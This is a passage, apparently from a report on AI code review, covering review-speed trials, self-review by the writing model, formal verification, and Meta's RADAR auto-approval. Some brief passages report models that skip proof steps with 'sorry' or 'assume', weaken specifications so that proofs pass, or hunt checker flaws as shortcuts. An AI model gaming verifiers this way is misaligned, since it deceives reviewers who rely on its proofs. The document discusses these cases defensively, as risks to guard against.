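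By the same strict measure, developers adopted 56.5% of human suggestions. AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted almost the same number from AI reviewers (about 14,600) as from people (about 14,500). But they left about 73,000 AI suggestions unused, compared with 11,000 human ones. AI reviewers therefore contributed many useful edits to these projects, but somebody had to sort through about five unused suggestions for each one adopted.

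Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues argue in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) that noisy comments contribute to developers abandoning changes. In their sample of public projects, 45.2% of changes with comments only from automated reviewers were merged, compared with 68.4% of those with comments only from people. They also searched the comments on 98 abandoned changes from the automated-only group for words that signal serious problems. In 60% of these changes, fewer than a third of the comments contained such words.

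This is weak evidence that the comments did harm. A change nobody wants will get no human comments and won't merge, whatever the AI reviewer writes. Chowdhury and colleagues also did not apply the word search to merged changes, so the comments on those may have been just as noisy.

### Whether review gets faster

Khare and colleagues ran the best-designed test of review speed, a controlled trial at Tata 1mg with over 200 engineers in July and August 2024. The AI reviewer DeputyDev reviewed a third of the changes, and the rest formed two control groups. Comparing the two control groups shows how much review times differ by chance.

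| | With DeputyDev | Control group 1 | Control group 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changes | 239 | 244 | 238 |
| Average review time | 198 hours | 240 hours | 278 hours |
| Median review time | 25 minutes | 46 minutes | 47 minutes |

The average time for DeputyDev's group was 17% lower than one control group's and 29% lower than the other's. But the control groups' averages differed by 38 hours, almost as much as the 42 hours between DeputyDev's group and the faster control group. A few changes that sat open for weeks can easily shift an average by that much. The medians are more convincing because they are nearly equal for the two control groups and about half as long for DeputyDev's group.

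The trial has other limits. Khare and colleagues excluded the largest quarter and smallest tenth of changes. In two of the four remaining size groups, DeputyDev's result fell between those of the two control groups, so it showed no clear benefit there. The trial used GPT-4o in a single pass, before the company introduced the six agents. It measured elapsed time, not time spent working, and Khare and colleagues attribute much of the gain to authors getting their first comments immediately instead of waiting for a colleague.

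A follow-up by Kumar and colleagues reports that average review time fell from 128.8 to 90.5 hours over a year. This can't show the effect of adding an AI reviewer, because DeputyDev was already reviewing changes during the earlier six months. The company instead added a tool for writing code between the two periods. In a survey of 228 developers, 71% found the reviews helpful.

The trial at Jellyfish was much smaller, comparing 18 of the company's own engineers before and after they began using Bugbot, an AI reviewer from Cursor. Changes per developer rose from 11.4 to 23.9 in about two months, but Jellyfish also says that the average change shrank from 1,481 lines to 268. Multiplying these figures gives 62% fewer lines per developer. Fewer lines can be good, and smaller changes are easier to review, but the engineers may have just divided the same work into more pieces. Bugs fell by 20%,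 which is also less impressive given the much larger fall in lines.

The size figures are doubtful. Jellyfish gives the same two averages for a 2026 comparison between Bugbot users and 54 other engineers, so one pair may be a mistake. In that later comparison, the median change took 17.8 hours for users and 5.5 hours for the others.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* found that, in public projects, reviews started by AI agents or involving several of them often reached a decision faster than reviews by people alone. No combination of people and AI was consistently better on both speed and quality, and most combinations with AI reviewers showed more signs of poor review practice. One such sign is a single reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. An AI reviewer that comments on every change automatically meets that criterion, so part of the apparent fall in quality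 comes from how quality was measured.

### More defects found or fewer human minutes

None of these speed figures shows that reviewers spent less time reviewing each change. An AI reviewer can find more defects and still make the review queue longer, because somebody has to check its comments.

The team with 720 reviewer minutes a day can check 36 changes at 20 minutes each. Suppose an AI reviewer adds three comments to every change and each takes five minutes to check. If the human reviewer checks them all, a review takes 35 minutes and the team can check fewer than 21 changes a day. If the coding agent and the author deal with the same comments before the human reviewer opens the change, and the cleaner code saves two minutes of reading, a review takes 18 minutes and the team can check 40 changes a day.

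The comment-value rule counts all the time a comment saves, including hours of debugging next month. The review queue depends only on the time reviewers spend today, so a comment can be worth posting and still slow the team down.

The AI review should therefore come before human review. The agent fixes what it can or disputes the comment, and the tests run again. A human reviewer then gets the change, with any unsettled comments marked. The author still spends time on this process, so a team should record authors' minutes as well as reviewers'.

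A team can test its own AI reviewer in a month:

1. For a random half of changes, hide the AI comments until the human reviewer has finished, then show them before the merge.
2. Ask reviewers and authors to note their minutes on every change.
3. Compare the total minutes in the two halves.
4. In the half with hidden comments, count the real defects that only the AI reviewer found, only the human found, or both found.

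The third step measures the time saved and the fourth measures the extra defects found, without anyone merging a known fault for the experiment.

### When a model reviews its own work

The AI reviewer is often the same model that wrote the code. In Zhong and colleagues' sample, an agent reviewed generated code in 928 conversations, and in 872 of them (94%) the same agent had written the code.

How much an AI reviewer helps depends on how far its mistakes overlap with those of the agent that wrote the code. Suppose the agent checks its own code and misses 40 of 100 defects. A reviewer that finds 60% of all defects, and whose misses are unrelated to the agent's, would catch about 24 of those 40. A reviewer that also finds 60% of all defects but misses the same 40 as the agent would catch none of them.

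Shared mistakes can arise in two ways. In the checkout example, the agent set a limit on making the connection and assumed it also covered the response. If the agent got this idea from something it read during the session, a fresh session that sees only the request and the finished code may not repeat the mistake. But if the model learned during training that the connection limit covers everything, a fresh session will probably repeat it. A different model is more likely to catch the mistake, though models trained on much the same public code will share some misconceptions.

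OpenAI's coding agent and reviewer are the same underlying model. In the recall test, the reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in generated code. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced the reviewer's computing budget, recall also fell faster on generated code. The agent and reviewer may miss the same kinds of bugs, or the bugs left in generated code may be harder to find. Either way, a fast, low-compute setting that works well on human changes may miss much more in generated ones, so a team should test it on generated code.

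Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code, based partly on the similar rates at which code authors act on its comments. Comparing these rates can't reveal a defect that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing, because the reviewer never comments on it. The researchers also watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this.

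The argument for using a different model is stronger than the direct evidence. Opus 4.7 found a bug that Opus 4.6 had missed, but it is also newer and generally better, so it may have found the bug for that reason rather than because it is a different model. A fresh session costs little and is a sensible minimum. To decide whether a second model is worth paying for, a team can test several candidates on generated changes whose defects were found only after the merge. If the current reviewer finds 60 of 100 defects, a candidate that finds 45, including 20 the current reviewer missed, may be more useful than one that finds 65 but adds only 8.

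### What a clean report is worth

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. Suppose one change in 200 would cause an incident, and the AI reviewer catches a third of these, as in Anthropic's replay. If it rarely comments on sound changes, a change that gets no comments still has about a one in 300 chance of causing an incident.

People may read code less carefully after seeing an AI review. Suppose human reviewers working alone catch 40 of every 100 serious defects, so 60 escape. If an AI reviewer catches a third of the 100 before they start, 67 are left for them to find.

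| Share of remaining defects that people catch | Defects that escape |
|---|---:|
| 40%, reading as carefully as before | 40 |
| 20%, reading less carefully | 53 |
| 10% | 60 |
| 0%, trusting the clean report | 67 |

With these invented numbers, the AI reviewer helps even if people become half as effective at catching defects. If people stop reading the changes altogether, more defects escape than before the team bought it. The last row also applies when a company deliberately lets an AI reviewer approve changes by itself.

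OpenAI says, without giving figures, that fewer of its merged changes now need bug fixes, which suggests that the benefit there has outweighed any loss of care by human reviewers. Other teams can measure this loss by occasionally planting a known defect in a change, hiding the AI comment about it, and seeing whether the human reviewer notices. The team must block the change from merging until someone removes the defect, and should tell reviewers that it does this.

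The wording of the report can also help. "No problems found" invites more trust than a list of what the AI reviewer did, such as the codebases it searched and the tests it ran. For the timeout change, an accurate report might be "Checked that checkout returns the flat rate when the connection is slow. Did not test a shipping program that connects and then stops responding." A human reviewer would then know which case to try next. If the AI reviewer crashes or runs out of time, the report should include that, because otherwise an unfinished review looks the same as a clean one.

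## Proving that a change meets a specification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, including cases an AI reviewer didn't try, and a machine checks the proof. For decades, verification took so much expert labour that few companies attempted it. AI models can now do much of that labour, although someone still has to decide what to prove.

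### From specification to checked proof

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, introduce the method with a function that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n. They write it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The work has four steps:

1. Write the specification. The input n must not be negative, and the result must equal n(n + 1)/2. Dafny marks conditions on the input with "requires" and guarantees about the output with "ensures".
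2. Write the code. A loop raises a counter i from 0 to n and adds each value to a running sum s.
3. Write the proof. For a loop, this mostly means finding an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true on every pass. Here it is s = i(i + 1)/2.
4. Run the verifier. It confirms that the invariant holds at the start, when i and s are both 0. The next pass adds i + 1 to the sum, giving i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. The loop stops when i reaches n, so the result is right for every n.

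An agent can do the second and third steps together. If the verifier rejects the result, it reports which condition failed and where, and sometimes gives an input that violates that condition. The agent then tries again.

Dafny and Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) pass these conditions to a solver, which automatically searches for values that would violate them. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, the agent builds the proof from explicit steps, and a core program called the kernel checks each one. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026), who is Lean's chief architect and therefore not neutral, argues for Lean's design. He reasons that a kernel of a few thousand lines is small enough for people to audit completely, and that other teams can write their own versions to cross-check it.

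Either way, nobody needs to read the proof. If the checker accepts it, its style and author don't matter. The reviewer does have to read the specification, which in the example is two conditions, because no checker can determine whether it describes what the team wants. If a later change rewrites the loop but leaves those conditions alone, the reviewer has nothing new to read about what the function returns.

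### A specification for sorting

A short specification can still be wrong. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting function and requires that the output be in order. In Dafny, |b| is the length of list b, and the arrow means "implies":

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

This program ignores its input and returns an empty list. It meets the specification because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

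The obvious repairs leave gaps too. If the output must also have the same length as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If it must also contain the same values, a program can turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 1, 2], which is in order and has the right length and the right values. The specification has to count how often each value occurs, which Dafny's "multiset" does:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
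  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The agent supplies the code below these lines. For any list of whole numbers, exactly one output satisfies both guarantees, so a program that returns a wrong list cannot satisfy them. It is useful to ask of any specification whether two different outputs could both satisfy it, and whether the team would be happy with either. If the shop sorts orders by price, the guarantees would allow two orders with the same price to appear in either sequence, but the shop may want the older one first.

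Weak specifications are common even in research. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a random sample of programs that had passed verification. Roughly 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that a model had translated badly from another language. These programs had valid proofs, but their specifications did not match the original tasks.

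### Using the old code as the specification

When a change should leave behaviour alone, the old code can serve as the specification, just as it supplied the expected answers for the replayed orders. This makes refactoring the cheapest case. For the shop's shipping calculator, the requirement takes three lines:

```dafny
lemma SamePrice(grams: int)
  requires 0 < grams <= 30000
  ensures NewPrice(grams) == OldPrice(grams)
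```

A lemma is a statement to be proved. The proof covers every weight, while replaying yesterday's orders through both versions finds a difference only if one of those orders triggers it. If the new version puts a parcel of exactly two kilograms in the wrong price band, the proof fails, and Dafny may report 2,000 grams as the counterexample. A computer could try all 30,000 possible weights, but proof becomes the better method when the price also depends on the destination, the basket and the date, because there are then billions of combinations.

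De Moura suggests using the same idea for new code. A person and a model write a simple, slow program that is obviously correct. The model then writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same results, so the reviewer reads only the slow program.

Amazon offers its customers a similar check in Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. According to its design paper, *Cedar* (2024), Cedar's analysis can prove that a reorganised set of rules grants exactly the same permissions as before. A person comparing two long lists of rules could easily miss a difference.

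Like a replay, an equivalence proof misses bugs that both versions share. It also covers only what the lemma compares, which here is the price and not the speed, the log messages or the calls to other programs. The prover must be able to represent both versions. The company Runtime Verification rewrote some of the Linux kernel's C code in Rust and compared the two by fuzzing, or running them on huge numbers of generated inputs. It then translated the Rust into Lean and proved it safe for all inputs, meaning that every run returns normally, stops with a controlled failure, or never stops. The evidence that the two versions agree therefore comes from the fuzzing, and the proof covers a narrower property that code that hung forever would also satisfy.

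### How well models write verified software

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the verifier's errors after each one. Breen and colleagues built an agent, AxDafny, that gets up to 20 attempts and keeps notes on what failed.

| Test | What the model writes | Best single system | Solved by at least one of nine models |
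|---|---|---:|---:|
| Dafny tasks (Bursuc and colleagues) | Code and proof | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus tasks (Bursuc and colleagues) | Code and proof | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean tasks (Bursuc and colleagues) | Code and proof | 17.9% | 26.8% |
| DafnyBench (Bursuc and colleagues) | Proof hints only | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| DafnyBench (Breen and colleagues) | Proof hints only | 92.7% | |
| Competition problems in Dafny (Breen and colleagues) | Code and proof | 56.4% | |

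In their summary, Bursuc and colleagues give the figures from the last column. The column before it is the relevant one for a team that uses one model.

DafnyBench consists of 782 verified programs from which researchers deleted the invariants and other hints. The model gets the code and the specification and has to restore enough hints for the verifier to accept the file. The best success rate in June 2024 was 68%. Breen and colleagues report 92.7%, against an earlier best of 86.2%, but Claude Opus 4.1 had already reached 89.2% in the 2025 tests, so the improvement is 3.5 percentage points rather than 6.5. Finding a proof for a small program that is already correct is now close to routine.

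Writing the program as well is harder. AxDafny solved 75% of the easy competition problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of all the problems with a single attempt at each, so the verifier's feedback made a large difference.

Breen and colleagues then ran the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems against the contest's ordinary tests. Only 38 passed. None gave a wrong answer, but 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. The solutions were slow partly because they had been converted from Dafny to Python, and partly because the agent chose algorithms that were easy to prove correct but slow to run, which the specifications allowed.

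These tasks are far from a typical change in a large codebase. Most of the tasks Bursuc and colleagues used can be solved in under 100 lines, and the specification is provided. A change to the checkout program starts from a request in English, touches several files and relies on a database and another company's shipping service. Models have also seen little code written for verification. Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million Python files. Dalek Bench, a benchmark described in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), is closer to real work because models complete and repair Lean proofs inside an existing repository.

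The models in the table date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Results in mathematics give some idea of how much.

### What the mathematical proofs show

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long, and mathematicians expected to need years to put it into a form that a computer could check. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days in 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, and produced about six billion output tokens. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, that output would cost about $150,000.

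Axiom Math has done the same for a whole reference work. Its agents converted the Stacks Project, roughly 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean, according to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. The company was unsure at first that this would work, because the theorems build on one another and the agents had to keep every connection intact. Its staff gave the agents a loose structure, and the agents found their own tasks to do in parallel.

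The role of experts has shrunk quickly. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an experienced user found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. In the Fermat run, people offered encouragement and an occasional remark about priorities. But early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which. The platform also stored each statement separately from its proof, so an agent could use another agent's result without reading the proof.

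Writing a proof therefore now takes little human labour, at least where the goal is clear. Anthropic notes that for Fermat's theorem, the only Lean that people wrote was one line stating the theorem. A program then confirmed that this line matched the version in Mathlib, the main public library of checked mathematics. Everyone agrees on what the theorem means, and it won't change. The shop's checkout has no such fixed statement, because its rules change whenever the shop adds a carrier or a discount, and its behaviour depends on programs that the shop doesn't control. Mathematicians also already knew that the theorem was true, whereas new code often has bugs, so an agent may spend days trying to prove something false. The checkout must also respond within two seconds, while a mathematical proof has no speed requirement.

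The closest result in software concerns zlib, a widely used compression library. De Moura describes how Claude, with little human guidance, rewrote it in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte. He concludes that the ability of models no longer limits verified software. But zlib is an easy case, as he partly concedes, because it processes its input in sequence and has a clear published standard. The theorem also has the same kind of gap as the first sorting specification, since it would still hold if compression and decompression both returned their input unchanged. The library's ordinary tests, which the Lean version also passed, help to close this gap.

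### Verified software in use

The best long-term evidence comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another). In 2009, its developers finished proving that its C code does exactly what its specification requires.

| | Original seL4 project |
|---|---:|
| C code in the kernel | 8,700 lines |
| C code covered by the proof | 7,500 lines |
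| Proof, written by hand | 200,000 lines |
| Design, code, documentation and proof | about 25 person-years |

These figures come from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, and the total includes inventing new methods and tools. The proof is about 27 times as long as the code it covers. The seL4 project reports no functional defect in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, it found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. Those defects make the record for verified code more convincing, because they show that people were looking for defects and that the same developers made mistakes in code without a proof.

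The project still runs hundreds of tests on every change, some to cover code outside the proof and others to check that the specification matches what the developers intended.

Maintaining the proofs took a lot of work. To prove that programs on seL4 can't read one another's secrets, Klein et al. (2014) needed a new scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next. Writing it took 1.8 person-months, while making the specification precise enough and repairing the existing proofs took 18.5. Later proofs didn't always take this much work. The proof that programs can't alter one another's data without permission took 7.4 person-months, because it could build on the specification and didn't have to deal with the C code.

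Gerwin Klein (2015), one of the developers, wrote on the project's mailing list that maintaining the proof took significant but sustainable effort. The effort was hard to predict, because a change to something central could invalidate much of the proof. The team chose its changes with this in mind and kept some experimental features on a separate branch until they were ready to verify. Few companies would choose which features to ship based on how hard they are to verify, so the method will spread only if agents can do most of the proof repair.

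Amazon used a less laborious method for Cedar. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes two versions of the program that decides whether to allow a request. The first is a readable model in Lean, and the developers proved key correctness and security properties about it. The second is the production code in Rust, which they test against the model on large numbers of random inputs. Both the proofs and the tests revealed subtle bugs before release. The proofs cover only the model, and only tests connect it to the production code, although De Moura writes that Amazon verified the Cedar engine. For most teams this is the more realistic example to follow. The production code can stay in its usual language, engineers can change it without repairing a proof, and the model provides reliable correct answers for the random tests.

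### What can still go wrong

The most likely failure is an incomplete specification, because the checker will accept a proof even if the specification omits required behavior. A simple precaution is to ask a second agent for the simplest program that satisfies the specification. For the first sorting example, it would soon suggest a program that always returns an empty list. A team can also plant faults in the code, as in mutation testing, and run the verifier on each faulty copy. If the verifier accepts a copy whose output has changed, the specification doesn't rule out that fault. A rejection is less informative, because the old proof hints may no longer fit the altered code. Ji's University of Waterloo thesis develops a related method that uses fuzzing to look for gaps in specifications.

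Every proof also rests on assumptions about hardware and other software. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an engineer had a Claude agent attack the Lean version of zlib with 105 million fuzzing runs. The agent found no memory faults in the application's own code, but it crashed the unverified part that reads ZIP archives, using a 156-byte file with an enormous stated data size. Overstating the size also exposed a bug in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size before reserving memory. If the request is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23, so the program reserves only 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them.

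Both faults lay outside the proof. A proof is useful because it narrows down where the team has to look for faults. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs leave out, including about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches, devices that write directly to memory, and secrets that leak through timing. People can review and test these items far more thoroughly than a whole system. Some items can also be removed from the list. On some processors, seL4's developers now check the compiler's output automatically, so they no longer have to trust the compiler.

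A proof can also contain a skipped step. Lean's "sorry" and Dafny's "assume" let an author leave out an argument while still working on a proof. Bursuc and colleagues had to block models from using these commands and from replacing a guarantee with one that is always true, although de Moura writes that a proof can't be gamed. Breen and colleagues search each file for such commands and confirm that every original condition is still there. The second check misses added conditions. If an agent adds a line to the second sorting specification requiring the input to be empty, every original condition is still there and the empty-list program is correct again. The server should therefore also reject new input conditions on the function, or simply use the approved specification from the main codebase.

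Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a subtler shortcut, in which Lean accepts a proof of a few lines. When asked for a piece of text from far beyond the end of a string, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. The proof used both answers to derive a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. This worked only because the proof assumed without proof, as an extra axiom, that compiled code is trustworthy. A single command that lists the axioms behind a theorem would have exposed this assumption. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

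The kernel can be wrong too. Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs in July 2026, either of which could be used to prove any statement. A researcher found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it didn't affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The second could get an invalid proof past even that procedure. An AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous conjecture exposed it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that an independently written checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug but had a different one, and that a single malicious proof could exploit both.

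An agent is very unlikely to hit a flaw like this through an honest mistake, but an attacker or an agent that has learned to look for shortcuts might find one. Using two up-to-date checkers from different teams makes such flaws much harder to exploit and takes only computing time.

Proofs also break when code changes, even if the new code is right. De Moura complains that solver-based proofs can fail after a solver update or a harmless rewording of the specification. Agents have helped most with repairing proofs, because they now do this kind of work well and nobody has to read the result. However, there is less evidence about repair in large codebases than about new proofs. A failed proof also doesn't show whether the code is wrong or the proof needs another hint. A team can give the agent a time limit, perhaps an hour, and if the proof still fails, send the change to a human reviewer marked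 as unproved.

Some qualities of a change can't be specified. No proof can establish that customers should pay a flat rate after two seconds, or that the next engineer will find the code easy to follow. The reviewer still has to judge these, but a proof frees some of the time they would have spent checking correctness. Some qualities that seem impossible to specify can still be proved. De Moura gives the example of encryption code that must take the same time whatever the secret key is. A proof can cover this requirement, which an ordinary test would probably miss. Limits on running time can be proved too, though they add work.

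### Choosing what to prove

De Moura would begin with cryptography, compression, storage engines, compilers and the code that reads data from outside, since so much other software depends on them. A company is better off using verified versions of these than writing its own. Within its own code, it can look for components with most of these features:

- A few lines can describe correct behaviour, and they will stay true while the code behind them changes.
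- A mistake would be costly or would go unnoticed for a long time.
- The inputs are too varied for tests to cover well.
- The component does its work without calling the network, a database or a clock, or can receive their answers as inputs.
- Developers or agents change it often.

The last point determines whether the proof saves review time. Suppose people spend 10 hours writing and checking the specification for the price calculation, and each later change then needs 15 minutes less reading. The time saved equals the time spent after 40 changes (600/15). If people also spend an average of 5 minutes per change on failed proofs, it takes 60 changes (600/10). A component that changes four times a year would need 10 to 15 years, so only preventing harmful mistakes could justify the effort.

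| Part of the shop | What the specification would require | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Faster shipping calculator | The same price as the old version for every order | Prove first |
| Access to orders | No customer can read another customer's order | Prove on a model, then test the real code against it |
| Coupons | The total falls by exactly the coupon's value, but never below zero | Prove if the rules change often |
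| Timeout on the shipping request | Every reply, error or expired limit leads to a price | Prove this part and test the time limit itself |
| Product page | Customers find it clear | Leave to people |

The timeout shows how to divide a component between tests and proofs. Whether the limit expires after two seconds depends on the network library and the operating system, so the right check is a test with a stand-in that connects and then goes silent. What checkout does next is ordinary logic, which a proof can cover. If the specification requires the flat rate whenever no price arrives, an agent that substitutes zero can't produce a valid proof. For lesser rules, such as requiring a response limit on every network call, a static analyser takes less work than a proof.

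## Sending changes to human or automatic review according to risk

Tests, analysers, AI reviewers and proofs all produce evidence about a change, but a team has to decide how much evidence each kind of change needs before merging. Some companies now automatically approve low-risk changes that pass machine checks and have people review the rest. The number of defects that get through depends on how well the company sorts changes by risk.

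The largest published example is Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues described in May 2026. Meta built it because code was being written faster than reviewers could review it. Changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with agents accounting for over 80% of the rise, and the changes that people merged grew by 105.9% in significant lines of code. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer submitted about three times as much code as a year earlier (1.51 × 2.059 ≈ 3.1). Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

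### The stages of RADAR

A change that fails any of RADAR's checks goes to a human reviewer. The stages run roughly in this order:

1. RADAR determines whether a person, a fixed transformation or an AI model wrote the change.
2. It checks eligibility. It excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law, and anything that requires an additional review. An automated tool also needs Meta's permission to use RADAR at all.
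3. It compares the change's risk score with a threshold. Meta states thresholds as percentiles, so P20 admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code and classifies each edit. It approves the change only if every edit is of a safe kind, such as removing dead code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk, such as a logic error or an exposed password, disqualifies the change.
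5. The automated builds and tests must have acceptable results. For human-written changes, RADAR checks this before it calls the AI reviewer.
6. An approved machine-written change waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can still reject it.
7. Daily caps limit how many changes certain automated sources can merge, from 10 to 2,000 each.

The waiting time helps only if somebody looks at the change during it, but the caps limit how many bad changes get through even if nobody does. If a tool starts making a mistake and people take three days to notice, a cap of 10 changes a day leaves at most 30 bad changes to undo, while a cap of 2,000 leaves up to 6,000.

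### Different paths for different authors

A fixed transformation is a program that makes the same kind of edit everywhere, such as replacing an outdated function call in thousands of files. People review the program once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer because each change contains little new to judge. However, a mistake in the program will recur wherever it runs.

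When a model writes the edits, they may differ from one another, so RADAR checks each one. Many come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance, which was merging about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study, 59% of them without human revisions. RACER works from runbooks, each a prewritten prompt for one kind of task. To qualify, a runbook needs a 60-day record of no production incidents, few reverts, few human rejections and a minimum number of merged changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

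A change's author must have an eligible job and belong to a team with an on-call rotation. If the change passes the first check, the author can merge it immediately and have it reviewed later. If it also passes a second, stricter check, the later review is waived. The author can always wait for a human reviewer instead.

| | Fixed transformation | AI-written change | Human-written change |
|---|---|---|---|
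| What people vet in advance | The transformation | The tool or runbook | The author's role |
| Default risk threshold | None | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Safest 5% |
| AI reviewer reads each change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Daily cap | No | For each runbook | No |
| Human review after the merge | No | No | Yes, unless waived |

RADAR is strictest with changes written by people, probably because a runbook repeats one routine job, while a person's change could be anything. The thresholds are defaults, and one organisation within Meta effectively switches off the risk score for machine-written changes and relies on the AI reviewer. The shop's timeout change would probably go to a human reviewer on any of these paths, because it alters what customers pay.

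### How a risk score sorts changes

Meta's first risk score was a logistic regression, a formula that weighs roughly a dozen facts about a change, including its size, the number of files it touches, whether those files have caused incidents before, and how many changes the author has merged. The formula doesn't use the code itself, so it may flag a harmless edit to a comment because the file has caused incidents before.

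Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained language models on 855,282 past changes, 1,981 of which had caused a severe incident. The model takes a change's title, test plan and edits as input and outputs 0 or 1. The risk score is the probability it assigns to 1. The score is useful for ranking changes but is not a realistic probability of an incident, because the researchers rebalanced the training data so that one change in six was harmful. Meta (2025) credits the score with eliminating its major code freezes, the periods around holidays and big events when developers could not merge changes.

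The recent figures for Meta's score are better than the first ones. When flagging the riskiest 10% of 181,052 later changes, the best model from Abreu and colleagues caught 42.3% of the changes that caused incidents, and the old formula caught 27.9%. The more recent example from Adams and colleagues gives 60%.

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause an incident. At that rate, 10,000 changes would include about 20 harmful ones. If a risk score flags 1,000 of the 10,000 and catches 60% of the harmful changes, the flagged group contains 12 harmful changes and 988 harmless ones, and the other 9,000 contain 8 harmful ones.

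| Riskiest changes sent to people | Harmful changes caught | Harmful changes left | Rate among the rest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 20 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 10% (Abreu and colleagues) | 42.3% | 11.5 in 9,000 | 1 in 780 |
| 10% (example from Adams and colleagues) | 60% | 8 in 9,000 | 1 in 1,125 |
| 50% (Abreu and colleagues) | 88.5% | 2.3 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,170 |

A team that reads only the riskiest tenth of changes still relies on its tests and AI reviewer to stop 8 of the 20 harmful ones. Reading the riskier half leaves only two or three harmful changes to those checks, but saves much less work.

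In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) built a risk score for Amazon's Prime Video that uses only the change itself, not information about its author. On 2,980 past changes, the score identified 79% of the harmful ones, and 93% of the changes it flagged were harmful. Measures of code complexity predicted harm much better than the number of lines edited. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given a few examples and asked to judge the same changes directly, found about as many harmful ones, but only 16% of the changes it flagged were harmful.

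These results look far better than Meta's, partly because harmful changes made up 5% of the sample. If only two in a thousand changes were harmful, as at Meta, the same error rates would reduce precision from 93% to about 32%. The test also mixed older and newer changes at random, so the model could train on changes made after the ones it had to judge. A trial on live changes was planned but had not started.

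Developers can do little with a risk score alone. Meta's review tool also shows the reasons for the score and possible remedies, such as a fuller test plan, smaller changes or a second reviewer. Liu and colleagues tried highlighting the blocks of code where the model's attention was highest. The top two blocks made up 26% of the lines on average and included the lines that caused the outage in 54% of cases. But 48 of the 55 engineers' responses were negative, and those who gave reasons complained that the highlights fell on test files and boilerplate.

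### What RADAR's results show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, at a peak of 25,000 reviews a day. The revert rate for changes it reviewed was one third of that for other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth. Median review time was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes.

These are good results for a system of this size, but they don't show that automatic approval is safer than human review, because RADAR chooses changes that are unlikely to fail. In the worked example, one in 83 of the flagged changes is harmful, compared with one in 1,125 of the others, before anyone has reviewed either group. If people reviewed the flagged changes and machines reviewed the rest, the machines would appear more than 13 times as safe even if they had prevented no incidents. RADAR also selects by the type of edit and the tool's record, which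 would widen the gap.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways. They also withhold the absolute rates. If two in a thousand other changes cause incidents, one fiftieth of that rate would mean about 21 incidents among the changes that RADAR reviewed. A lower rate for other changes would mean fewer. Domain experts examined the incidents by hand and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though that is hard to be sure of in hindsight.

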